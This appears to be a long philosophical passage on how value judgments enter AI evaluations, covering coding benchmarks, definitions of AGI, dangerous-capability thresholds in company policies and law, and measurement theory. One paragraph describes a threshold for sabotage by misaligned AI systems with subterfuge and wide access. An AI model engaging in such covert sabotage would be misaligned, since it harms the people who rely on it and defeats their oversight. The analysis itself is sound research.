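When people call an electrician competent, they usually mean that the electrician's work meets the standard the job requires. As with the capable poisoner, the word needn't be praise. But the standard may depend on value judgments. A competent electrician leaves the wiring safe enough, and someone has to decide how much risk of fire is acceptable. How much this matters for AI evaluations depends on who or what does the grading.

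A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its standard is validity, which leaves almost no room for non-cognitive values. But the program doesn't test whether the theorem is interesting or whether anyone can follow the proof, and a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

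Evaluations usually grade code with unit tests, which run the software and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, uses them to grade repairs to 500 faults from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and succeeds if its own repair passes tests it hasn't seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82), or 16% of the whole benchmark. The flaws are probably rarer among the problems OpenAI didn't audit, because it picked problems that models often failed.

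In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a model that repaired the fault with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one problem's tests covered three faults, but its description mentioned only one, in a mathematical function.

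A model could also score well on the benchmark for the wrong reason, by remembering details from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its working on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and the software version that had introduced it, which it had evidently learned in training.

None of these errors involves a dispute about values. People who disagree about what makes software good can still agree that a test shouldn't reject a working repair over a name the task never mentioned. The audit shows that unit tests can measure functional correctness badly, which is a reason to write better tests.

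### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, may refuse to merge a proposed change (make it part of the project) even if the code works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports an experiment in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. They rejected some changes because the code didn't work or broke something else, and others because the style was poor or the code ignored the project's conventions.

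The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may be out of date. METR says it did not find a limit on what the models could do, since they had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. The study measured the models' performance, in Chomsky's terms, and did not establish their competence.

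The maintainers thought the human changes were on average 90% of the way to being acceptable. They mostly agreed that the work was nearly good enough, and differed about whether the last few defects mattered. This is a better sign that the standard is subjective than the 68%, because people also disagree about plain facts, and a maintainer reviewing old code without the usual automated checks might just make mistakes.

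The software company Cognition has turned this kind of judgment into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say that models can already write correct code, and that the question now is whether they can write good code. Maintainers wrote the benchmark's tasks based on their own projects and defined what "mergeable" means there. A model that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, count toward the score with weights the maintainer sets.

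One task was to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and an older command for the rest. A user would see the same text either way, but the solution failed because it violated a blocking criterion. Lu and colleagues explain that if somebody later changed where the new function sends its warnings, the lines of a single warning could end up in different places.

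That explanation is partly factual, since it predicts what would happen after a certain change. Rejecting the code because of that risk is a prudential judgment, which makes sense for a project that people will maintain for years but much less for a script that someone will run once and delete. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such criteria is "inherently subjective". To keep the grading fair, they have each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and write a valid solution quite unlike the original to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

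Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, including unstated requirements that a model could infer, such as repairing the same fault everywhere it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third place to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so these figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the higher standard.

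Cognition uses "mergeable" in a stricter sense than whether maintainers would merge a change. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project actually merged, because reviewers had found problems such as overlooked edge cases. In one case, Cognition's checks uncovered a security flaw in code that the maintainers had accepted. The benchmark therefore measures whether a change deserves acceptance by standards that maintainers endorse on reflection, and their actual decisions are only evidence of this.

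Once the maintainers have written down their criteria, an evaluator can check a model's code against them without caring about the project, just as the detective needn't share the poisoner's aims. This is harder when a criterion uses a word like "readable", because a grader needs some sense of what makes code easy to work with to apply it to a new solution. Cognition uses language models for some of this grading. If they do it reliably, that counts against McDowell's claim about the outsider.

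### Values in definitions of human-level AI

Similar choices arise when people compare AI with human intelligence in general. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a thick concept, because calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and judges it desirable. They conclude that every definition of human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), depends on someone's view of what is valuable. They don't regard this as a defect, but they want people to acknowledge it and give more of those affected a say in the choice.

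Definitions of AGI differ in what they require a system to do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak's test is whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system might meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

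Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that even definitions meant only to give researchers a common vocabulary involve choices. *Levels of AGI* (2023), for example, is meant to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress. But the best scale for measuring progress may not be the best one for assessing risks, and nobody can design a scale for assessing risks without deciding which risks matter most. *Levels of AGI* also leaves out physical tasks without explaining why.

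Part of this argument proves less than Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest. They often point out that a definition affects which research gets funded and which systems companies build, but those are consequences of adopting the definition, and a neutral finding can have consequences too. Someone can also apply OpenAI's definition without sharing its priorities. An economist can find out which work people pay for, and whether machines do it better, while believing that unpaid care matters more.

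Their discussion of goals is stronger. Many AI researchers define intelligence as skill in achieving whatever goals a system has, so a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could be highly intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence might also include working out which goals are worth pursuing. An evaluator who used that definition would have to judge the goals, just as someone who calls an act courageous has to judge what it was for. Values may influence the choice between the two definitions, but only the broader one requires a value judgment each time someone applies it.

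*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) concedes that its term "True Intelligence" expresses approval, but holds that its five conditions for having it, which concern a system's architecture, are not evaluative. This separation seems possible, since an engineer could check whether a system met the conditions without approving of it. However, meeting the conditions doesn't by itself show that a system deserves approval.

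The word "reasoning" is therefore compatible with neutrality in most capability evaluations. It can describe a process without judging it, and when it also means reasoning correctly, the standard is usually validity or truth. The exceptions are tests of reasoning about what to do, and the phrase "real reasoning", which is unclear until the speaker says what is missing.

"Competence" is value-neutral as linguists use it, but in everyday use it depends on what a job requires, which is usually a prudential judgment and sometimes a moral one. An evaluator can report that a model meets a particular employer's or maintainer's standard without endorsing that standard, but one who calls the model a competent programmer without naming a standard has taken a position on which defects matter.

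## How thresholds for dangerous capabilities are worded

A danger threshold is a standard, like an employer's requirements, but the company that applies it has usually also written it. The wording marks the point at which the company thinks a model needs stronger safeguards, so any value judgments in it are the company's own.

A threshold can have up to five parts: an ability, the person the model would assist, a baseline for comparison, the size of the possible harm, and the judgment that this much risk is unacceptable without further protection. Companies often put that judgment in the surrounding policy instead.

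Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two levels of danger, High and Critical. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and calls the framework's thresholds "critical capability levels". The table takes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons from all three documents and divides them into the five parts. Italics mark words that seem to contain an embedded evaluation.

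| Part | Anthropic, known weapons | Anthropic, novel weapons | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | *significantly* help to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | replace *scarce* expertise in designing and deploying a weapon | give *meaningful* help in creating known threats | give uplift in reference scenarios |
| Person assisted | people with *basic* technical backgrounds | a *well-resourced* team | *novices* | actors with low to medium resources |
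| Baseline | none stated | the best AI models of 2023 | tools available in 2021 | none stated |
| Size of harm | *serious* potential for *catastrophic* damages | *comparable* to COVID-19, or worse | *severe* harm, which OpenAI defines with numbers | additional expected harm at *severe* scale |
| Judgment that the risk is unacceptable | developers should show that attackers won't become *significantly* more likely to succeed | the same, to a *higher* standard | safeguards should *sufficiently* minimize the risk | developers should reduce the risk to a *manageable* level |

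Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is the one it calls CB-1 in its system cards.

### What the model does and whom it helps

In Anthropic's wording, "significant" must mean that the help is large enough to matter, which depends on what people would do with it. An increase of two percentage points in their success rate would be trivial if they were baking bread, but perhaps intolerable if they were making a nerve agent. Statistical significance, which means that an effect is probably not due to chance, isn't enough. A trial with half a million volunteers might find a statistically significant increase from 1.0% to 1.1%, which would hardly be a significant help. OpenAI's word "meaningful" involves the same judgment. An evaluator could avoid that judgment by reporting only the increase, but the report would then not establish whether the model had crossed the threshold.

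"Novice" is easier to separate from values. In everyday English a novice is someone who isn't good at something yet, so the word applies a standard of skill. But OpenAI uses it for anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. An evaluator can check whether someone has such a degree without making a judgment about weapons.

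The reason for choosing this group involves a value judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explained that helping such people "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this sort of damage. A company that worried mainly about governments would have set a different threshold.

Anthropic's wording for novel weapons relies more on facts. The model must be able to replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing them. In the footnotes, "scarce" means perhaps hundreds of suitable specialists worldwide, and a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes. Someone indifferent to biological weapons could apply most of these criteria.

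But the wording also assumes that expertise is the main barrier. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* points out that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier too. If access turned out to be the main barrier, Anthropic's description would have a false presupposition, and it would be unclear what a model had to do to meet it. That would be a factual mistake, which nobody could correct by changing their values.

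Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns sabotage by misaligned AI systems, roughly those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, rather than assistance to a person. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe "irreversibly" and "substantially" more likely. Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends on both, since a model could cross it without any new ability if a company gave it more access. Even a neutral test of what the model can do would therefore be insufficient to determine whether it meets the threshold.

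### The baseline

Any claim that a model helps someone compares what they can do with the model to what they could do without it. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons doesn't specify what they would have instead of the model. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a hypothetical world where the best AI models available are those from 2023.

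The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. In an invented example, 1% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 8% with the AI models that other companies already offer, and 9% with a new model. It would be correct to say that the new model makes success nine times as likely as it was with the tools of 2021, and also that it makes success only an eighth more likely than it is with the models already on offer.

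Under the old baseline, a company has to answer for help its rivals would have given anyway, whereas under the current one, ten companies could each add a percentage point and each truthfully say it had made little difference. Choosing between these baselines is a moral and political question, because it means deciding how to divide responsibility for a shared danger, but once someone has chosen, the uplift is a matter of fact.

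Anthropic partly avoids choosing between absolute risk and added risk by promising to analyze both. In its regular Risk Reports, it commits to saying when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with those models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

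### Putting a number on harm

Some definitions use figures to define words like "severe". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in 2025, sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

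TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft of a federal bill uses California's figures of $1 billion and 50 deaths or serious injuries. In its own policy, the company instead uses the term "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It addresses California's SB 53 in separate documents.

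An attack that killed 60 people would therefore be catastrophic by California's definition, but not severe by OpenAI's and probably not catastrophic by Anthropic's. The three could agree on every fact and still set different thresholds, because each threshold depends on a judgment about how bad an event must be before it calls for special treatment.

A threshold that reflects a value judgment is still useful, because people can apply it without sharing the judgment. A drink-driving limit of 0.08% reflects a view about how much danger on the roads is tolerable, but a police officer can measure a driver's blood alcohol without holding that view. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether 51 deaths are a catastrophe can agree that 51 deaths exceed a threshold of 50.

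The figures also contain less obvious judgments. SB 53 treats a death and a serious injury alike. If its two limits are meant to mark equally bad events, each person killed or seriously injured is equivalent to $20 million in property damage. The same calculation using the low end of OpenAI's ranges gives about $100 million per person. Legislators and companies may not have intended these exchange rates, and may simply have picked round numbers.

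Because SB 53 requires the harm to come from a "single incident", a thousand separate attacks that killed ten people each would cause 10,000 deaths without any of them being a catastrophe under the law. There may be good reasons to leave smaller attacks to the ordinary criminal law, but they depend on a view of what SB 53 is for. Even with a numerical threshold, someone still has to make a value judgment about how likely 50 deaths must be before the risk is "material".

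Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 falls between a numerical threshold and a purely verbal one. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, almost three times the official count. The pandemic also closed schools and destroyed jobs. An attack that killed 20 million people would be clearly comparable, but anyone judging a less deadly and more disruptive attack would have to decide how to weigh deaths against disruption.

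OpenAI also distinguishes dangers by how new they are. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, whereas a Critical one could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". Whether a pathway is new is mostly a historical question. But a familiar disease such as smallpox might kill more people than a new one, so novelty doesn't measure the size of the harm. Ranking new pathways higher makes sense if society is less prepared for them, which is a further factual claim.

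OpenAI also uses novelty to decide which dangers to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A severe harm that nobody yet knows how to measure would fail this test, so the criteria are based partly on what is practical as well as on what is bad.

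### Whether "risk" is a thick concept

The philosopher Niklas Möller argues in his doctoral thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), that risk and safety are thick concepts. A risk is a possibility of something bad, so nobody can list the risks of an action without some view of what is bad. Möller also rejects the idea that such a concept is just a factual description with an evaluation attached, which puts him closer to the inseparable view.

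Ordinary English gives him some support. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might talk about the risk of rain, while a farmer in a drought would talk about the chance of it. "There's a risk that the patient will recover" suggests that the speaker wants the patient to die, and so does the question "Is there a risk that the patient will recover?" Like the thick words "chaste" and "lewd", "risk" conveys an evaluation even when the speaker doesn't assert that a risk exists.

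Unlike "lewd", "risk" has an obvious neutral counterpart. Replacing "risk" with "probability" in these sentences removes only the suggestion that the outcome is unwelcome. This is the basis for the usual reply to Möller, that risk is only probability multiplied by loss. If a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 200 people, the risk is two expected deaths. A terrorist who hoped for more deaths would calculate the same number.

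A person who counts deaths has chosen a question, as evaluators do when they test virology instead of persuasion, but the answer doesn't seem to depend on their values. When an analyst adds deaths, injuries and money into one total, the result does depend on values, because the weight given to each is a value judgment. The analyst could avoid this by reporting each kind of loss separately.

The formula also leaves out things people care about when they call something risky. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of helping with an attack that kills 100 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of helping with an attack that kills 10 million. Both have ten expected deaths, but many people would worry more about the second model, and all three companies' thresholds reflect such a view by concentrating on very large harms. Using expected deaths alone to show how seriously to take each model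 is also a value judgment, because it assumes this difference doesn't matter, though simply reporting the figure is not.

Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that safety depends on how much people know as well as on probability and harm. A bridge is safer, in this sense, if its estimated chance of collapse comes from decades of records than if the same estimate is based on a guess. Most estimates of the danger from AI are based on guesses. The extent of people's ignorance is a fact, but calling a model safe also requires a judgment about how much ignorance is acceptable.

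Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" is close to the formula. If the reply to Möller is right, evaluators could in principle estimate this harm neutrally, at least if they specified which harms to count. But no number of expected deaths is dangerous or safe by itself, so someone has to set the limit above which the expected harm counts as "too dangerous".

### How much risk is acceptable

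Anthropic used to include this limit in its definition of a threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy defined a capability threshold as a level of ability that signals "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" under existing safeguards, and a corresponding need to upgrade them. On that definition, anyone who says that a model has reached a capability threshold is also saying that the company ought to upgrade its safeguards, so the term both describes and guides action, as thick concepts do.

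A biologist who thinks open access to science is worth almost any risk could agree that a model meets an individual threshold, such as significantly helping undergraduates make weapons, and still deny that it needs more safeguards. Others might find this view appalling, but it isn't contradictory.

Anthropic's revisions also separate the description from the judgment. The 2025 and current wordings for known weapons both concern models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, although Anthropic has removed nuclear and radiological weapons and added the phrase about catastrophic damages. The company has changed its promises about such models much more. In 2025, it promised to keep risk to "acceptable levels" whatever other developers did. It now regards that as a mistake, because the world might become less safe if careful companies paused while careless ones continued.

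In place of that promise, Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. In its Risk Reports, it also explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. Someone could therefore accept every finding about a model's abilities and still dispute how Anthropic weighed the benefits.

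OpenAI's equivalent standard is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, calls this "super vague" and objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds both necessary and enough at any level of capability. This is a good objection, because a standard for High capability should give some idea of how much protection that level needs, and "sufficiently" means only that there should be enough.

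The European Union makes developers explicitly responsible for this judgment. Its AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "significant" impact and by negative effects on, for example, public health and fundamental rights, but it doesn't specify a number of deaths. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show compliance with the Act. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own criteria for accepting these risks. It must define measurable tiers of risk, explain how it uses them and justify its choice.

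The Code makes it harder than SB 53 does to say in advance what would be unacceptable, and two companies could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. But the Code requires each company to defend its judgment in its own words, whereas California's legislators made part of that judgment for everyone by setting a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

### Anthropic's changes in 2026

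Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Both thresholds show how a company decides what a threshold should cover when its first description turns out to be inadequate.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, for example by designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing work or dramatically reducing technical barriers. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now covers only models that can replace scarce experts.

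Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others. A model might make a novel weapon easier to develop without replacing any world-leading specialist, for example by making each specialist much faster. The new wording is more precise and requires fewer judgments about what counts as "substantial", but whether it is better depends on whether the cases it leaves out are dangerous.

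Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research more often. This threshold is meant to catch the point at which AI speeds up AI development so much that other dangers arrive very quickly. The company also mentions threats to international security and "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Counting such disruptions as a danger is a political judgment, since a country that gained power might welcome them.

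In February 2026, the threshold was that AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers. If capabilities normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, on a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, AI would have to produce two years of progress, a factor of 81 (9 × 9), in one year.

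The two readings are far apart because progress depends on more than researchers' work, such as the computing power needed to test ideas and train models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would need to become roughly four to nine times as fast for overall progress to double. A company that had only doubled its researchers' productivity would be well short of the threshold as Anthropic meant it.

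In July, Anthropic dealt with another unclear case, in which AI progress is steady or slowing but much faster than it would be without AI tools. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly progress from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3, but AI tools keep it at 9. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before.

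Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count, because such a trend might well continue without speeding up. The current wording therefore requires progress to be at least twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling. Alternatively, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

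The February wording left the case of the chip shortage open, and Anthropic settled it by considering the threshold's purpose, which it describes as capturing "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Williams would have predicted much the same, since he thought that people extend a concept to new cases by considering the interest it serves. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a defender of shapelessness might suspect that no description will ever cover exactly the cases that worry people.

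A simpler explanation is that nobody yet knows how AI research speeds itself up. The doubtful cases were about which trends are likely to reinforce themselves, a question that evidence could answer. Once Anthropic had chosen the wording, outsiders could also apply it. Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold, and METR found it plausible that the July models had done so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Because the policy covers what Anthropic may "observe or expect", a forecast is enough to meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared the threshold met in November on the basis of a forecast.

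Mowshowitz doubts that companies will follow such wording literally. He expects a company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. He also expects a company to act as if the threshold had been crossed if a model technically stayed below it but was plainly risky in the way the threshold was meant to catch. On this account, companies act on their own judgment of the danger and use the threshold only as a guide.

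He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because committing in advance is meant to guard against rationalizing later. He accepts that they may relax a threshold on good evidence, but wants a much stricter standard for doing so when a model is about to cross that threshold. A company that followed this advice would sometimes restrict a harmless model, but people who disagree with it about what is dangerous could check whether it had kept its commitment.

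## Whether defining a term by a test removes the values

A company's commitment is easiest to check when it is tied to a score on a named test. If "dangerous capability" means scoring above 0.80 on that test, an evaluator can mark the answers, compare the score with the threshold and report the result without having any opinion about biological weapons. Defining a concept by a measurement procedure is called operationalization, and it seems to let evaluators keep the word "dangerous" while leaving the values out.

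### Nagel's two kinds of value judgment

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the classic defence of this approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He was answering critics such as Leo Strauss, who thought social scientists couldn't describe human affairs truthfully without words like "cruel", and therefore couldn't avoid value judgments. Nagel agreed that such words usually express disapproval, and that separating the disapproval from the description can be difficult in practice. But he thought it was always possible in principle, because people use "value judgment" in two senses.

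Franco, in *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, explains the difference using Nagel's example of anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, but "normal" is vague because the number varies between animals and in the same animal over time, so a physiologist has to judge whether a particular animal's count is low enough. Nagel called this a characterizing judgment, and Alexandrova calls it estimating. Someone who says that anaemia is a bad condition is appraising. The physiologist can estimate without appraising, but nobody can sensibly call an animal's anaemia bad without first judging that the animal is anaemic.

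An evaluator who follows Nagel can say, "If dangerous capability means scoring above s on test T, this model has it." For example, if notable capability in virology means scoring at least as well as the average human expert on the VCT, then Claude Mythos 5.1 has it. Someone who thinks that standard is absurdly low or the test is useless can still accept this claim, because accepting it doesn't require agreeing with the definition.

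Nagel thought his distinction didn't depend on any theory about what value judgments are. Robert Alexander objected in 1974 that it did. If Philippa Foot was right that an act must be rude if it causes offence by showing disrespect, then some estimates entail appraisals, and a scientist who establishes the facts also establishes the value judgment. Alexander's solution was that a scientist's job ends with the facts. Any appraisal that follows from them is either a further conclusion, which the scientist can leave to others, or the same facts in different words. If a model doubles novices' success at making nerve agents, it may follow that the model is dangerous, but the evaluator needs no moral premise to measure the doubling. Franco thinks Alexander's solution fails because the amount of evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be, but that objection concerns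 accepting results, not defining terms.

A more immediate difficulty is that the conditional claim is too easy to make. If dangerous capability means scoring above 90% on a spelling test, nearly every recent model has it. That claim is true and neutral, but it gives no information about danger. A dishonest company could define dangerous capability as a perfect score on a test with one impossible question, such as one of the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, and then truthfully report that none of its models met the definition. Anderson, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, holds that values guide research illegitimately when they drive it "to a predetermined conclusion". The company's definition would do this, even though every conditional claim based on it would be true.

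### From a concept to a score

The spelling test lacks construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the construct. Defenders of neutrality therefore need a method that turns "dangerous" into a score, keeps the two connected, and shows where any value judgments come in.

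*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a measurement method from political science. Researchers start with the background concept, which includes everything people mean by a term. They narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition with a list of observable indicators and a rule for combining them. Then they build instruments, such as questions, marking guides and instructions for graders, and use them to measure it.

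Wallach and colleagues' main example is measuring how much a system's output demeans social groups. Researchers might choose certain groups, list patterns such as likening a group to animals or a disease, and count how often each occurs. Someone with a disability might object to this definition because the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". If a programming error dropped one pattern from the total, the instrument would be faulty even if the definition were fine. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, so only people who can follow the technical details can join the argument about what the word should mean.

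For a biological threshold, the background concept would include everything people fear when they call a model dangerous. A systematized concept might be the increase in the proportion of science undergraduates who can produce a plan that specialists consider workable. The instrument would be the tasks and the marking guide, and the measurement might be an increase of six percentage points. People who disagree about the definition could still accept that measurement.

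This is close to what Nagel wanted, with the values concentrated in the definition. But Wallach and colleagues don't treat the later steps as neutral. The kinds of validity they recommend checking include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of measuring. For example, a company that uses its scores to suppress demeaning text might also block people who ask for advice about being demeaned. If that makes the measurement less valid, then validity depends partly on values. A follower of Nagel can reasonably reply that such harm is a reason not to use the measurement that way, but doesn't make the measurement inaccurate.

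Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the operations and scales people choose to measure it. This is true, but the dependence is often mathematical. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Similarly, a model that scores 0.58 may not be twice as capable as one that scores 0.29. Concluding that it is from the scores alone would be a mistake about scales, regardless of a person's values.

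### How well researchers define what they measure

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues checked how far researchers follow these steps. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out irrelevant articles, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

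Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Of the articles, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

These figures are approximate, because two reviewers assessing the same article agreed only moderately, and whether a definition is contested is partly a matter of opinion. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, so it probably missed many tests for dangerous capabilities.

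Many of the faults have nothing to do with values. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle larger ones. Researchers can correct this by adding questions with larger numbers, just as they can add a missing definition. Contested definitions are more of a problem for Nagel. Alignment benchmarks, for instance, are often meant to measure qualities such as "harmlessness", and a researcher who defines harmlessness precisely has taken a side in the dispute over what it means.

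Even benchmarks with the same label may measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They set aside eight because the models' scores were too close together or distorted by formatting problems. If the benchmarks in a group measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order, and that order should differ more from the rankings in other groups.

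Capability benchmarks passed the first half of this test but mostly failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with one another. This may be because some models are better at nearly everything, which Desai and colleagues did not adjust for. Safety benchmarks often failed the first half. Different benchmarks for bias sometimes produced almost unrelated rankings, as did different benchmarks for refusing harmful requests.

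In a comparison covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. In one popular test of bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The test's rankings of models were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

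Researchers found that mistake about what a test measures by collecting more data, but more data won't settle every such question. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. So a customer who defines "safe" as refusing harmful requests will tend to rank the same models in the opposite order from a customer who defines it as not refusing harmless ones. Each ranking can be correct under its own definition. Which one should be called a safety ranking depends on how bad it is to comply with a harmful request and how bad it is to refuse a harmless one.

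*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about a hundred critiques and concludes that no benchmark is neutral. Part of the case is that benchmarks affect how companies train and market their models, but a neutral finding can have effects too. The conflict between the two meanings of "safe" is better evidence against neutrality, because it concerns what the score measures.

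### Alexandrova's replies to Nagel

Alexandrova argues, against Nagel, that scientists should not try to eliminate mixed claims. These are empirical claims with at least one term whose definition depends on a value judgment. For example, "Access to this model makes catastrophic attacks more likely" is mixed because defining "catastrophic" requires a judgment about how bad an attack must be. "Access to this model raises volunteers' scores by ten points" is mixed only if marking their answers requires a value judgment.

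People can make mixed claims without noticing. A scientist may choose a measure because she thinks it best captures well-being, or she may just follow her field's standard procedure and so rely on a judgment that its founders made. Similarly, an engineer who runs a test exactly as the manual describes and then reports that the model is dangerous has adopted the views of whoever wrote the manual.

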